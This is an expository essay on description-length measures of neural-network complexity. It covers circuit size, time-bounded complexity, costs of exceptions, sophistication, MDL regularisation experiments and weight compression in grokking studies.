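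The parity function outputs whether the number of 1s among n bits is odd. Its smallest circuit of AND and OR gates has exactly 3(n − 1) gates, or 57 for 20 bits, if NOT gates aren't counted. Describing each gate takes 17 bits: one for its type, seven for each of its two inputs, and one per input for a possible NOT. The whole circuit therefore takes 969 bits, compared with 1,048,576 for a table of the function's outputs. The choice of language still matters, because 19 gates are enough if exclusive-or gates are allowed. But changing the set of gates multiplies the size by at most a constant, which is three in this case.

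Exact minimums like this one are rare. *Simple Circuit Extensions for XOR in PTIME* (Carmosino, Dang and Jackman, 2025) lists six functions or groups of functions with proven lower limits on circuit size, and only the odd-or-even function has a known exact minimum. For counting 1s modulo 4, the proven limit is about 4n gates and the best known circuit has about 5n. Shannon proved in 1949 that almost all functions need on the order of 2ⁿ/n gates, which is about 52,000 for 20 bits. Yet the best proven lower limit for a specific function in NP, the class of problems whose solutions are easy to check, is about 5n, or 100 gates for 20 bits. Proving that a function has no small circuit is therefore very hard, even though circuits have no loops.

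Computer scientists call the general task the minimum circuit size problem: given a table and a number s, decide whether a circuit with at most s gates computes the table. Checking a proposed circuit is easy, but nobody knows whether the problem is NP-complete, which would make it as hard as any problem in NP. Jackman (2026), in *XOR-SE in PTIME*, explains that a fast method for solving it would mean that one-way functions, which are easy to compute but hard to reverse and which cryptography depends on, do not exist. A proof of NP-completeness would settle another open question about the limits of computation. Ilango, in *SAT Reduces to the Minimum Circuit Size Problem with a Random Oracle*, presents what he considers the strongest evidence yet that the problem is NP-complete.

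The versions most relevant to neural networks are known to be hard. Carmosino and colleagues report that the problem is NP-hard for functions with several output bits, such as addition. They report the same for partial tables if the proof may use randomness, and researchers can see only part of the table when a task has very many inputs. Exhaustive search for a description of s bits involves about 2ˢ candidates. Hirahara, Ilango and Williams (2024) reduced the work to roughly 2^(4s/5). For a description as long as the 504-bit addition program, this lowers the exponent from 504 to 403, which makes no practical difference.

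Circuit size has another drawback for cases like Othello-GPT. A circuit can share some gates between patterns, but it can't define a check once and reuse it for every square. The regularity that keeps the generator to five lines therefore does little to reduce the circuit's size.

### Running time

A language with loops can express that regularity, but it also allows programs that are short and extremely slow. *Algorithmic Thermodynamics* (2010) gives the example of a very short program that runs for a million years before it answers. Suppose a network always chose the best move in Othello. A short program can compute the same function by trying every continuation to the end of the game, so the function meets the criterion. But a network the size of Othello-GPT performs only about 25 million multiplications per move, far too few for this search early in the game, so it would have to choose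 its moves some other way, perhaps with thousands of heuristics.

Time-bounded complexity, Kᵗ(x), deals with this by measuring the length of the shortest program that prints x within t steps. Setting t to the number of steps available to the network rules out exhaustive search. The limit should apply to each input separately, because the network answers one at a time. It should also count sequential steps, because Othello-GPT has too few of them to replay a game move by move. The addition loop needs at most ten rounds for sums up to 1,000.

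Kᵗ is computable because a search can stop every program after t steps, but computing it is still impractical. Goldberg and colleagues explain that if secure one-way functions exist, no efficient algorithm can decide for every string whether Kᵗ is below a given value.

Leonid Levin's measure adds a charge for time instead of setting a limit:

Kt(x) = min (length of p + log₂ t),

where the minimum is over all programs p that print x, and t is the running time of p. Doubling the running time costs one bit. This is a natural price for someone searching through all programs, because allowing one more bit of length also doubles the work. The measure is computable too, since a program that runs for long enough can no longer have the lowest total.

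Levin's measure, however, penalizes running time far too lightly to rule out procedures that a network can't execute. Visiting every arrangement of the Othello board once would take about 7 × 10²⁹ steps, but this adds only 100 bits to the measure, as much as about 12 characters. A fixed limit on steps is better for this purpose.

Logical depth measures how slow the short programs for an object are. Bennett (1994), in *Complexity in the Universe*, imagines a computer that runs random programs. P(x) is the probability that it prints x and stops, and Pₜ(x) is the probability that it does so within t steps. Short programs contribute most to these probabilities, because a random process is more likely to produce them. The object is t deep with b bits of confidence if

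Pₜ(x) / P(x) < 2^(−b).

With b = 10, programs that finish within t steps account for less than 1/1,024 of the probability. A random string is shallow because the best way to produce it is to print a stored copy, which is fast. A string of zeros is also shallow because a short loop prints it quickly. A deep string has short programs, but they are slow, and any fast program for it is longer than necessary. Bennett's candidate is the second million digits of π, although nobody has proved that they lack a short, fast program.

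The addition table is shallow, since both programs for it are short and fast. A table of the best Othello moves might be deep. If so, a network that always played the best move might need a long description because no short procedure is fast enough, and further training could not change that. A long list of heuristics therefore doesn't show that a network has failed to find the algorithm unless a short algorithm exists that the network could run.

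### The network's own architecture as the language

The network's own architecture is a less arbitrary choice of language. The weights are then the program, the architecture is the machine that runs it, and the length might be the number of non-zero weights. If the architecture has a fixed number of layers, the network has time to execute every program in this language.

Musat (2026), in *Minimum Neural Weight Norm = Kolmogorov Complexity*, proves that a measure of this kind is closely related to Kolmogorov complexity for one type of network. The weight norm ‖θ‖ is a measure of the overall size of the weights, and common training methods include a penalty that keeps it small. Musat considers networks whose weights are all multiples of a fixed number δ. For a function f, the smallest possible norm satisfies

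min ‖θ‖ₚᵖ / δᵖ ~ K(f) / log₂ K(f).

The numerator on the left is the sum of the weights' absolute values, each raised to the power p, where p is at least 1. The symbol ~ means that the ratio of the two sides approaches 1 as K(f) grows without limit. If every non-zero weight is δ or −δ, the left side is the number of non-zero weights.

The logarithm arises because a weight's position, as well as its value, carries information. A value stored at fixed precision takes a fixed number of bits, but recording the position of a non-zero weight in a large matrix takes about log₂ K(f) bits. Musat turns any network into a program by listing these positions. To turn a program into a network, he stores the program as a pattern of zeros and non-zeros in a weight matrix and adds a fixed set of weights that read and run it.

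By the limiting formula, a function with a complexity of a million bits needs about 50,000 non-zero weights. The matrix in the proof is much less economical at that size. For a program of n bits, it uses about

n / log₂(n / (log₂ n)⁴)

non-zero weights, or roughly 375,000 for a million bits. At 65,536 bits, the outer logarithm is zero and the construction breaks down. Another construction might do better, but the proof gives no useful figure for a 504-bit addition program. The weights that read and run the stored program also add a fixed cost, much like the constant in the invariance theorem.

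The theorem requires a looped network, which applies the same layers as many times as necessary and has a growing memory. Neither Llama3-8B nor Othello-GPT works this way. A transformer that writes out intermediate steps can also be universal, but the models in the arithmetic studies had to answer without them. Unlimited looping also makes running time a problem again. For networks without loops, Musat refers to a 2025 result by Jacot that relates the smallest norm to circuit size instead.

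Musat stresses that the theorem concerns the network with the smallest possible norm, which training may not find. The norm of a trained network gives only an upper bound on the complexity of its function. For example, the lookup network for addition has four non-zero numbers for each of its 501,501 neurons, about 2 million in all, although a 256-bit program computes the same function. Because every copy of a neuron adds to this count, it shows that the network is a large table, which the length of the 872-bit program that prints the weights does not. Showing that a network is much larger than necessary requires a smaller one that does the same job, and proving that no smaller one exists is generally infeasible. According to Goldberg and colleagues, researchers are still trying to prove that some specific function needs more than a polynomial number of gates in a two-layer circuit of threshold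 gates, which resembles a simple neural network.

Using the network's architecture as the description language can also reverse the verdict. In Python, a program that compares two numbers takes 32 characters, or 256 bits, while the 54 rules for comparing numbers take about 1,000 bits. In a network with ten input lines for each digit, the 54 rules are 54 non-zero weights, and any network needs nearly that many to tell the digits apart. The heuristics are therefore about as short as a program for this task can be in the network's language. That language is the right one for finding out whether training produced a compact solution, but people who have to write the solution down and check it will still want to know its length in a language they can read.

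## How to charge for exceptions and approximation error

A readable description of a trained network will usually be wrong about some inputs, whatever language it is written in. A two-part code includes corrections for these inputs. Their length counts towards the total and can easily exceed the length of the description itself.

### Listing the exceptions

Suppose a rule is wrong on k of N inputs and each answer takes m bits. The corrections have to say where the exceptions are and what the network answers there. There are C(N, k) ways to choose k inputs out of N, so the corrections take

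log₂ C(N, k) + k·m bits.

Grünwald and Vitányi use the first term to describe a string of coin tosses. They state how many 1s the string has, then give its position in a numbered list of all strings with that many 1s. For a rule with exceptions, a 1 marks each input on which the rule fails.

This code is shorter than a list of separate positions, like the one for the alternating string of 1,000 letters, because such a list also records the order of the positions, which is irrelevant. Leaving out the order shortens the description of 86 exceptions from 860 bits to about 420, and the rule with its exceptions stays shorter than the string until there are about 280 exceptions.

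A network that adds two numbers with a sum of at most 1,000 and gets 1% of the 501,501 pairs wrong makes 5,015 mistakes. Identifying those pairs takes about 40,500 bits, and recording the network's answers to them takes 5,015 × 9.97, or about 50,000 bits. The total is 90,500 bits, or 18 bits per exception. The rule itself, one line of Python, takes 256 bits, less than 0.3% of the whole description. The rule and corrections together are still only 1.8% of the size of the input-output table.

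These figures are for mistakes that follow no pattern. If every wrong answer were exactly ten too high or ten too low, one bit would correct it, and the total would fall to about 45,500 bits.

### When a sub-rule pays for itself

There may also be a pattern in where the mistakes occur. Suppose the network forgets to carry whenever the first number ends in 7 and the second in 8, so that it answers 65 for 27 + 48. This affects 4,950 pairs, again about 1% of the total. Listing them as exceptions would take about 89,000 bits, but this program reproduces them all:

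```
a=int(input());b=int(input())
print(a+b-10*(a%10==7)*(b%10==8))
```

This description has 63 characters, or 504 bits, 248 more than the plain rule. Two networks with almost the same accuracy can therefore need descriptions of very different lengths, one of 504 bits and the other of more than 90,000.

A sub-rule is worth adding if it is shorter than the corrections it replaces. At an error rate of 1%, taking one exception off the list saves

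log₂((N − k)/k) + m ≈ 16.6 bits.

A sub-rule of 248 bits shortens the total description if it corrects 15 exceptions without creating new ones. A sub-rule of 40 bits, the length assumed earlier for one heuristic in Llama3-8B, has to correct only three.

This calculation doesn't limit the number of sub-rules. A network with enough patterned mistakes could justify 500 of them at 248 bits each. Together they would take 124,000 bits, nearly as much as the 3,200 heuristics take, and the plain rule would be a tiny part of the description.

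The plain rule would still handle most inputs. If each of the 500 sub-rules corrects 20 exceptions, together they cover 10,000 inputs. Without the plain rule, the description would have to list the answers to the other 491,501, which takes about 4.9 million bits. Deleting any one sub-rule adds only 20 entries to the list of exceptions. In a set of heuristics, such as the 54 rules for comparing numbers, no part saves so many more bits than the others. A rule with exceptions gradually becomes a set of heuristics as the sub-rules cover more of the inputs and the plain rule saves fewer bits.

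### Probabilities instead of answers

When the outputs are quantities, a rule can be slightly off rather than simply wrong, and a small error takes few bits to correct. The lecture note *Minimum Description Length Learning* gives the example of values between 1 and 8, recorded to the nearest 0.1, which take 7 bits each. If the rule Y = X + 2.0 is never off by more than 0.1, there are only three possible errors, and 2 bits are enough for each. The rule itself takes 72 bits to state and saves 5 bits per value, so it shortens the total description once there are at least 15 values.

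A description can also come close to a language model's probabilities without matching them. Log loss is the usual way to count this error in bits. If a description gives an answer probability q, encoding that answer takes log₂(1/q) bits, which is 1 bit when q is 1/2 and 10 bits when q is 1/1,024.

Suppose that for some pair of numbers the comparison network gives "first" a probability of 0.9 and "second" 0.1, while the description says 0.8 and 0.2. The average cost of encoding the network's answer is

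0.9 log₂(1/0.8) + 0.1 log₂(1/0.2) ≈ 0.522 bits.

A perfect description would still need 0.469 bits, because the answer is uncertain. The difference, 0.053 bits, is the fair charge for the error. It is known as the Kullback–Leibler divergence,

D(p‖q) = Σ p(y) log₂(p(y)/q(y)),

where p(y) is the network's probability for the answer y and q(y) is the description's. *Compressibility Measures Complexity* (2025) uses it in the same way, as the expected excess length per symbol. The charge looks negligible, but a gap of this size on all 999,000 pairs adds up to 53,000 bits, about 53 times the length of the network's 54 rules.

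Log loss agrees with the list of exceptions where both apply. Let the description of the adding network give the true sum a probability of 0.99 and divide the remaining 0.01 equally among the other 1,000 answers. Each pair that the network gets right then costs 0.0145 bits, and each mistake costs 16.6 bits. The total is 7,200 + 83,300, which is again about 90,500 bits. (The description has to leave some room for error. If it gave the true sum a probability of 1, a single mistake would cost infinitely many bits.)

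The summed divergence is the number of extra bits needed to transmit one sampled answer for each input. Writing down the network's scores would take far more, about 8 billion bits for the whole task at 16 bits for each of 1,001 possible sums. Transmitting ten samples per input would take ten times as many extra bits as transmitting one, for the same gap between description and network. The size of the charge therefore depends on how much of the output we choose to reproduce.

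### Which inputs count

The corrections get longer as the number of inputs grows, while the rule stays the same length. In the addition task, correcting patternless mistakes at a rate of 1% takes about 0.18 bits per input. A second description that reproduces every answer, mistakes included, might take 100,000 bits. For sums up to 1,000, the plain rule with its corrections is shorter, at 90,750 bits. If the largest sum rises to 1,050 while the error rate and the second description stay the same, the second description is shorter. With enough inputs, the corrections for any fixed error rate become longer than any description of fixed length.

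*From Entropy to Epiplexity* (Finzi, Qiu and colleagues, 2026) describes the same effect for training data. The log loss grows with the size of the dataset, and the best model typically gets longer too, because more data make finer patterns worth describing.

A larger task makes an exact rule shorter relative to the table. But if a rule makes patternless mistakes on 1% of inputs, the number of mistakes grows with the table, so the ratio L/T stays above 0.01 however large the task becomes. A cut-off at 0.01 would therefore reject every network with such mistakes, even if its rule fits on one line.

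How well addition describes GPT-J can depend heavily on the range of numbers and the prompt, so any estimate has to specify both. Nikankin and colleagues found that GPT-J answered 23% of additions correctly for numbers up to 300, while Kantamneni and Tegmark, with a more detailed prompt, got 80.5% for numbers below 100. If the mistakes have no pattern, the addition rule with its corrections is about 85% as long as the table in the first setting and 29% as long in the second.

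A table counts every input once, but some inputs come up more often. Suppose the adding network never fails when both numbers are below 100, so all 5,015 mistakes are among the other 491,501 pairs. If 90% of users' questions involve two numbers below 100 and the rest are spread evenly over those other pairs, only about 0.1% of the answers users see are wrong.

Weighting the inputs gives an average correction length, about 0.022 bits per question in this case. The total depends on how many questions the description should cover, and there is no natural number to choose. The corrections take about 22 bits for 1,000 questions and 2,200 bits for 100,000.

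### Tolerating some error

Instead of counting errors toward the description length, one can set a maximum error rate ε and find L(ε), the length of the shortest description that is wrong on at most that share of the inputs. Varying ε gives a curve of description length against error rate. These descriptions are lossy, because a reader can't recover the exact outputs from them. Rate-distortion theory, a branch of Claude Shannon's information theory, studies the same trade-off for random data.

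The shape of the curve of description length against tolerated error is more informative than any single point on it. The adding network with patternless mistakes has a very short description if those mistakes are tolerated and a very long one otherwise. The 54 rules for comparing numbers instead reduce the error in stages. The 18 rules for the hundreds digits settle every pair except those with equal hundreds digits. If the network answers "first" whenever the scores are tied, these 18 rules are wrong on 5% of pairs. Adding the 18 rules for the tens digits cuts the error to 0.45%, and the last 18 remove it.

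| Tolerated error | Adding network, in bits | Comparison network by its own rules, in bits |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 256 | 333 |
| 1% | 256 | 667 |
| 0.5% | 48,000 | 667 |
| 0 | 90,750 | 1,000 |

All these lengths are upper bounds. The sharp drop for the adding network suggests one rule with unrelated mistakes, while the gradual decline for the other network suggests several parts that each improve the answer. A researcher who picks the tolerance after seeing the curve can make either network look simpler than the other.

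The curve also depends on what counts as an error. If only exact sums count as correct, a program that ignores the units digits of both numbers is almost useless, because it is right for only 1% of pairs. But its answers are only about 9 too low on average, which is close enough for estimating a bill.

### Separating regularity from noise

Sometimes there is a natural place to stop adding detail to a description. Grünwald and Vitányi consider how to send a picture of rain through a channel that is too narrow for the whole picture. The sender can transmit just that the picture shows rain, and the receiver can place the drops at random. The result shares the original's properties except for the positions of individual drops.

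Andrei Kolmogorov proposed a way to make this precise in two talks in 1974. Let x be a string, such as the table of a network's answers. A model of x is a finite set S of strings that includes x. Kolmogorov's structure function gives the size of the smallest such set that has a description of at most α bits:

h(α) = min {log₂|S| : x ∈ S, K(S) ≤ α}.

K(S) is the Kolmogorov complexity of the set, and log₂|S| is the number of bits needed to pick out x given the set.

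For the adding network, the set of all possible tables is a model that takes almost no bits to describe, but picking out the network's own table from it takes about 5 million bits. A few hundred bits describe a much smaller set, which contains every table that differs from true addition on exactly 5,015 inputs. Picking out the network's table from this set takes 90,500 bits, so h(α) drops steeply. After that, a longer model can only record individual mistakes, and each bit added to the model saves at most about one bit in picking out the table.

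The sophistication of x is the model length at which the steep part ends, which is the smallest α where the model and the choice of x within it are together as short as the shortest program for x, to within an allowance c. By this measure, the adding network has a few hundred bits of regularity and about 90,500 bits of noise. Ordinary two-part coding doesn't always separate regularity from noise this way, because it can't distinguish between equally short totals. Grünwald and Vitányi point out that the set containing only x always gives a total close to the minimum, although it copies every mistake into the model.

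Sophistication keeps patternless mistakes from counting against an otherwise simple network, but it does the same for patternless heuristics. Low sophistication therefore can't distinguish a procedure with random mistakes from a random collection of heuristics. Suppose a network uses 3,200 heuristics with arbitrary labels and effects, at 40 bits each. The set of all functions that 3,200 heuristics of this form can compute has a short description, and picking out the network's function from that set takes up to 128,000 bits. If no shorter description of the function exists, the sophistication is again small, and the particular heuristics count as noise.

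Sophistication, like Kolmogorov complexity, is impossible to measure in general. *Kolmogorov Last Discovery?* (2023) explains that nobody can prove that a two-part description is close to the shortest. For the same reason, Finzi and colleagues add, nobody can identify a particular string of high sophistication, although such strings exist. According to *Quantifying the Rise and Fall of Complexity in Closed Systems* (2014), even approximating sophistication involves two linked searches, one over possible models and one over ways to specify x within each model.

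The definition causes other problems. *m-sophistication* (2010) notes that the value is unstable when the allowance c changes. The value also depends on which models the definition permits. *Algorithmic Statistics* reports that if a model can be any program, including programs that run forever on some inputs, the regular part has a length of about zero for all data. The model can then be an interpreter for a universal language, so the whole shortest program for x counts as noise.

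With stricter rules, the model can contain things that nobody would recognise as a pattern. *On the equivalence between minimal sufficient statistics, minimal typical models* (Bauwens, 2009) showed that the shortest adequate model of a string contains enough information to decide which programs halt, up to a length that depends on the string. For some strings, the only adequate model is essentially the string itself.

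Finzi and colleagues avoid some of these problems by limiting the running time. They consider a random source of data X and look for the program P that minimises

|P| + E[log₂(1/P(X))]

among programs that run within a time limit T. The first term is the program's length and the second is the expected log loss. They call the length of the best program the epiplexity of the data, and the log loss that remains is the time-bounded entropy.

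The time limit changes what counts as noise. Suppose a network's mistakes came from a cipher with a secret key. They would have low Kolmogorov complexity, since a short program containing the key can print them all. But an observer with limited time and no key couldn't tell them from random mistakes. Finzi and colleagues prove that data from a cryptographically secure generator have nearly the maximum time-bounded entropy and almost no epiplexity. Their theorem about high epiplexity guarantees only that for some sources it grows with the logarithm of the data's length, far more slowly than they observe in some natural data.

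### Training with a charge for length

The balance between length and error also affects which network a training method selects. Training usually minimises log loss on the examples, often with a regularisation penalty to reduce fitting to chance patterns in the sample. The L1 penalty is proportional to the sum of the weights' absolute values, and the L2 penalty to the sum of their squares. *Recursive Language Models Generalize Out of Domain* (2026) describes such norms as common proxies for simplicity.

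The size of a weight is an imperfect proxy for its description length, because a small number can have a long description. *A Minimum Description Length Approach to Regularization in Neural Networks* (Abudy, Well and colleagues, 2025) compares a weight of 0.1, or 1/10, with one of 0.02234, or 1117/50,000. The second weight is smaller but takes more bits to write down. In principle, a network could store its entire training data in the digits of a single small weight.

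They tested an objective that counts these bits directly by adding the network's description length to the log loss on the training data. This length covers the number of units, their types, activation functions and biases, the connections, and every weight, written as a fraction.

The tasks were six artificial languages, in which a network had to predict each next symbol of a string:

- aⁿbⁿ: some number of a's followed by the same number of b's.
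- aⁿbⁿcⁿ: the same with three letters.
- Dyck-1: correctly matched parentheses.
- Dyck-2: correctly matched parentheses and square brackets.
- Arithmetic syntax: nested additions such as ((1+1)+(1+1)).
- Toy English: sentences such as "dogs think that dogs sleep".

Each language assigned a probability to every string. The networks were small and recurrent, so they read one symbol at a time and kept a memory. Their units could be connected in any way.

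For each language, Abudy and colleagues began with a "golden" network that gives the right probabilities at every step. Gradient descent can't optimise the length term, so they used a genetic algorithm, which makes random changes and keeps the best variants, to modify the network under different objectives. If an objective is sound, the search should keep the golden network or find one at least as good.

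The table shows the percentage by which each network's log loss exceeds the lowest value that the true probabilities allow. The loss covers all strings up to a certain length, weighted by probability. In these runs, the search could change both the weights and the connections. Even without a penalty, it could not make a network more than three times as long as the golden one.

| Language | MDL | L1 | L2 | No penalty |
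|---|---|---|---|---|
| aⁿbⁿ | 0.1 | 0.2 | 11.4 | 13.0 |
| aⁿbⁿcⁿ | 0.0 | 0.1 | 3.2 | 0.6 |
| Dyck-1 | 0.1 | 7.5 | 10.7 | 15.1 |
| Dyck-2 | 2.0 | 16.1 | 21.3 | 12.5 |
| Arithmetic syntax | −0.4 | 1.0 | 1.4 | 7.0 |
| Toy English | 2.0 | 12.6 | 21.0 | 39.4 |

(The negative value is possible because the test leaves out longer strings.)

The MDL objective did best on every language. Under the other objectives, the networks grew longer and fitted the training sample better than the true probabilities do, a sign that they had learned chance patterns in the sample. For Dyck-1, the network was 113 bits long under MDL and 1,140 bits under L2.

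When the search could change only the weights and biases, the differences almost disappeared for aⁿbⁿ and aⁿbⁿcⁿ but remained large for the harder languages. On Toy English, the excess was 0.8% under MDL, 12.7% under L1 and 39.3% under L2. Abudy and colleagues also used gradient descent, without the MDL objective, to train golden networks for three of the languages, which also drifted from the perfect solution, though usually by less. In *Bridging the Empirical-Theoretical Gap in Neural Network Formal Language Learning*, Lan, Chemla and Katzir had already found that the correct solution for one simple language is not an optimum of the usual objectives.

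The claim that MDL selects perfect solutions over approximations is too strong, however, because it does so only when there is enough training data for the approximation's extra loss to exceed the bits it saves in network length. On Dyck-2, the search replaced a golden network of 579 bits with one of 327 bits that is 2% worse on the test. The shorter network has the lower total because it saves 252 bits and adds only 9 to the encoding of the training data. In the experiment with fixed connections, the search found a network of 490 bits that is as accurate as the golden one. This is 163 bits longer than the approximation, so if the approximation's extra loss grows in proportion to the data, the accurate network has the lower total only with about 19 times as much training data.

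On Toy English, the MDL network gave zero probability to a symbol that can occur, which makes the log loss infinite. Abudy and colleagues replaced such zeros with a probability of 10⁻¹⁰, which adds about 33 bits to the loss each time the symbol occurs. The 2% in the table therefore depends partly on that choice.

The experiments also started from networks that already solved the task. They show which objective keeps a good network, but not whether training would find one from a random start. The golden network for Dyck-1 came from a search with the MDL objective, so it is unsurprising that the same objective kept it.

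### Noise or behaviour

Anyone describing a trained network has to decide whether to count the network's own mistakes in the description length. One reason to leave them out is that scientists treat measurement errors in a similar way. Grünwald and Vitányi describe a record of planetary positions as the law of gravity plus a list of measurement errors. An astronomer learns the law from the record without trying to explain each error. Similarly, if twenty networks with different random starting weights all add correctly 99% of the time but fail on different pairs, their mistakes probably reveal little about their common method. Counting the 90,500 bits needed to encode those mistakes would hide a method that takes 256 bits.

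The comparison with astronomy has a weakness. Measurement errors come from the telescope and not from the planet, but a network's mistakes come from its weights. If it always picks its highest-scoring answer, it gives the same wrong answer every time it gets the same input. (When a chatbot picks its words at random according to the network's probabilities, some wrong answers do come from the random choice, and the Kullback–Leibler divergence makes no charge for that randomness.)

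A network's mistakes are also evidence about its method because, as Marr observed, different algorithms tend to fail in different ways. A network that adds digit by digit might fail mostly on sums with many carries, while one that combines heuristics might not. We lose this evidence if we treat the mistakes as noise.

The length of a description of the function can't settle that question alone. If Llama3-8B gets 3% of additions with numbers up to 300 wrong, and the mistakes have no pattern, the addition rule and a list of exceptions take about 43,000 bits. The 3,200 heuristics take 128,000 bits, which would be longer even if they predicted every mistake. The extra length is justified only if the goal is to explain how the model arrives at its answers, including the wrong ones.

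It makes sense to look for patterns in the mistakes before ignoring them. With a tolerance of 1%, a researcher would accept plain addition as a description of the network that fails to carry after 7 and 8, and miss the sub-rule that explains all 4,950 mistakes. This matters most to people who want to rule out hidden failures. Even counting the bits needed to correct every mistake gives them little help, because the count doesn't depend on how much harm a mistake does. If somebody tampers with an otherwise perfect adding network so that it gives one wrong answer, correcting the description takes about 29 bits, however much damage that answer can do.

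## Estimating the complexity of a trained network by compressing its weights

Every description length so far has required someone to work out what the network does. Compressing the weights with a file compressor gives an estimate without that step. The compressed weights, together with the programs that decompress them and run the network, describe the network's function completely, so their total size is an upper bound on the length of the shortest description.

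### Rounding, simplifying and compressing

Compressing the raw weights saves little. Training starts from random weights and itself involves chance, and much of this randomness remains in the final digits, where a compressor finds no pattern. DeMoss, Sapora and colleagues (2024), in *The Complexity Dynamics of Grokking*, remove it before they compress:

1. Replace each weight matrix with a simpler one of lower rank, if this saves space.
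2. Round every remaining number to the nearest multiple of a step size Δ.
3. Run the simplified network on the training examples, and reject it if its loss differs from the original's by ε or more.
4. Otherwise, compress it with bzip2, a standard compression program, and record the file size.
5. Try other settings for the rank and Δ, and keep the smallest file.

A matrix of rank k is a sum of k matrices, each a column multiplied by a row, so k(m + n) numbers are enough to specify an m × n matrix of rank k, instead of its mn entries. A 128 × 512 matrix of rank 10 takes 6,400 numbers instead of 65,536. Rounding weights to the nearest multiple of Δ = 0.1 turns 0.5731 into 0.6, which the file can store as the integer 6.

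The estimate describes the simplified network, which may behave differently from the original. DeMoss and colleagues mostly use ε = 1. If the loss uses natural logarithms, as is usual, a network that originally gave every correct training answer a probability of 100% can be simplified until it typically gives them 37% and still pass the check. Correcting for this takes up to 1.44 bits per training example. The check also covers only the training examples, and the simplified network may give different answers on other inputs. A bound on the complexity of the original function would have to include corrections for those differences too.

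### Grokking and the trigonometric solution

DeMoss and colleagues applied the method to networks that first memorise their training examples and generalise much later, as Nanda and colleagues' modular-addition network did. This behaviour is called grokking, and Power and colleagues first reported it in 2022.

The modular-addition network is also the standard case of an algorithm found in a small network. It adds the angles u = 2πka/113 and v = 2πkb/113, for a few frequencies k. For this it needs products such as cos u cos v, which it can get from a non-linear step. The simplest such step is squaring, which Mehendale and Chopra (2026), in *Subspace Crystallization in Grokking*, used in one of their own networks:

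(cos u + cos v)² = cos² u + 2 cos u cos v + cos² v.

The middle term contains the product. Adding and subtracting such products gives the sine and cosine of u + v. To the score of an answer c, with the angle w = 2πkc/113, each frequency then contributes

cos(u + v − w) = cos(u + v) cos w + sin(u + v) sin w.

The values of cos w and sin w are fixed for each answer, so the output weights can store them.

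For 100 + 30 modulo 113, the right answer is 130 − 113 = 17, which scores 1 at every frequency. The wrong answer 18 scores 0.998 at k = 1, almost the same as 17, but only −0.61 at k = 40, so combining several frequencies gives the right answer a clear lead.

### Complexity during training

DeMoss and colleagues trained transformers on addition, subtraction, multiplication and division modulo 113. Each task had 12,769 equations. They trained one-layer transformers on 20% of the equations for addition and multiplication, and two-layer transformers on 30% for subtraction and division.

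The experiments compared three kinds of training. The first had no regularisation, and the second used weight decay, which shrinks the weights slightly at every step. The third combined weight decay with a penalty that favours low-rank matrices and random noise in the weights, which stops the network from relying on small differences in their values.

All the regularised networks grokked, and none of the unregularised ones did. In one example, the network fitted its training data after a few hundred steps but generalised only at around step 100,000. The compressed size of the regularised networks rose as they memorised and fell as they generalised, while that of the unregularised networks rose and stayed high. *Grokking From Abstraction to Intelligence* (2026) likewise reports that several measures of complexity drop together when a network generalises.

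The compression method has to be fairly good to reveal this. In an online summary, DeMoss and colleagues note that the compressed size of the raw weights stays roughly flat throughout training. Rounding without the low-rank step produced files about twice as large as the full procedure did, and did not show the rise and fall in the networks trained with weight decay on addition and subtraction.

The full procedure compresses 30 to 40 times better than naive methods, but the result is still too large. The one-layer network, which uses trigonometry, has about 226,000 weights, or 7.2 million bits at 32 bits each. A file 30 to 40 times smaller would have around 200,000 bits, more than twice the 87,000 bits in the complete table for addition modulo 113. The network would therefore fail the description-length test if it were judged by file size alone.

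The same problem affects the guarantee that DeMoss and colleagues calculate for new inputs. With probability at least 1 − δ,

error ≤ training error + √((K + 2 log K + log(1/δ)) / 2n),

where K is the complexity and n the number of training examples. With 2,554 examples, the square root is below 1 only if K is below about 5,000 bits. An error rate can never exceed 1 anyway, so a larger K makes the guarantee empty, and it was empty for all their networks. The change in file size during training is therefore more informative than the size itself.

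### Whether compression causes generalisation

DeMoss and colleagues suggest that this change in complexity is the central mechanism behind grokking. Mehendale and Chopra tested a related idea with effective rank, which is roughly the number of directions a matrix uses. Their one-layer transformers memorised the training examples for addition modulo 97 within 250 steps, but took between 6,500 and 21,000 steps, depending on the random start, to reach 95% accuracy on new examples. The effective rank of the MLP's input weights fell most steeply about 900 steps after the networks reached that accuracy.

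Forcing matrices to have a low rank from the start did not make the networks grok sooner, and limiting the rank of the matrix that encodes the input numbers stopped 15 of 20 runs from grokking. Compression therefore looks like a result of generalisation rather than its cause. Effective rank still fell by about 60% in transformers that grokked and by 15–23% in those that only memorised, so the degree of compression distinguishes the two.

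Compressibility also depends on training settings that have little effect on whether the network solves the task. Mehendale and Chopra trained simpler networks, which had one hidden layer and no attention, with different amounts of weight decay. All of them generalised after about 13,000 steps, even without weight decay. Later in training, the effective rank fell by 14.9% without weight decay and by 0.5% with the most weight decay.

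The measured complexity also depends on the choice of tolerance. In the same kind of network, 65 of 128 directions were enough to preserve accuracy, but keeping the outputs within 10% took at least 122. As training continues, the gap between the scores of the right answer and the next-best answer grows, so a cruder copy of the network still gets the answer right. A tolerance on the loss has a similar problem, because the loss hardly changes once the gap is large. A smaller file may therefore mean that the network has become more confident, not simpler. In the transformers, the stricter test on outputs did show a real simplification, from 27–53 directions per matrix to 8–13.

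### Estimates from small programs

Ordinary compressors miss patterns such as the digits of π. *Characterizing Learning in Deep Neural Networks using Tractable Algorithmic Complexity Analysis* (Bakhtiarifard, Wilson and colleagues, 2026) instead uses a table of the outputs of tiny programs. Other researchers built the table by simulating trillions of small Turing machines (simple abstract computers) and counting how often they printed each pattern of 0s and 1s. A pattern that many machines print probably has a short program, so its estimated complexity is −log₂ of its share of the outputs.

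The table covers only small patterns, such as 4 × 4 squares of digits. The block decomposition method cuts a larger array into blocks of that size. It estimates the array's complexity by taking each distinct block's estimated complexity plus log₂ of the number of times that block occurs, and summing these values. The array must consist of 0s and 1s, so earlier studies reduced each weight to a single binary digit.

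QuBD, the new estimator, keeps more detail by rounding each weight to one of 256 levels and writing the level as eight binary digits. The leading digits of all the weights form one array, the second digits another, and so on. QuBD estimates the complexity of each of the eight arrays separately and adds the results. Bakhtiarifard and colleagues then divide the total by the score for random numbers, so 100% means the method found no structure.

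They tested the QuBD score on networks with 0.6 to 13.7 million weights that learned to classify small pictures of clothing. With more training pictures, accuracy rose and the score fell. They report that the largest network's score dropped to about 5% of its initial value. Neither gzip, another standard compressor, nor the older block decomposition method showed a meaningful relation to learning. But they applied gzip to the raw weights, which DeMoss and colleagues had already found uninformative. It would have been fairer to simplify the weights before compressing them.

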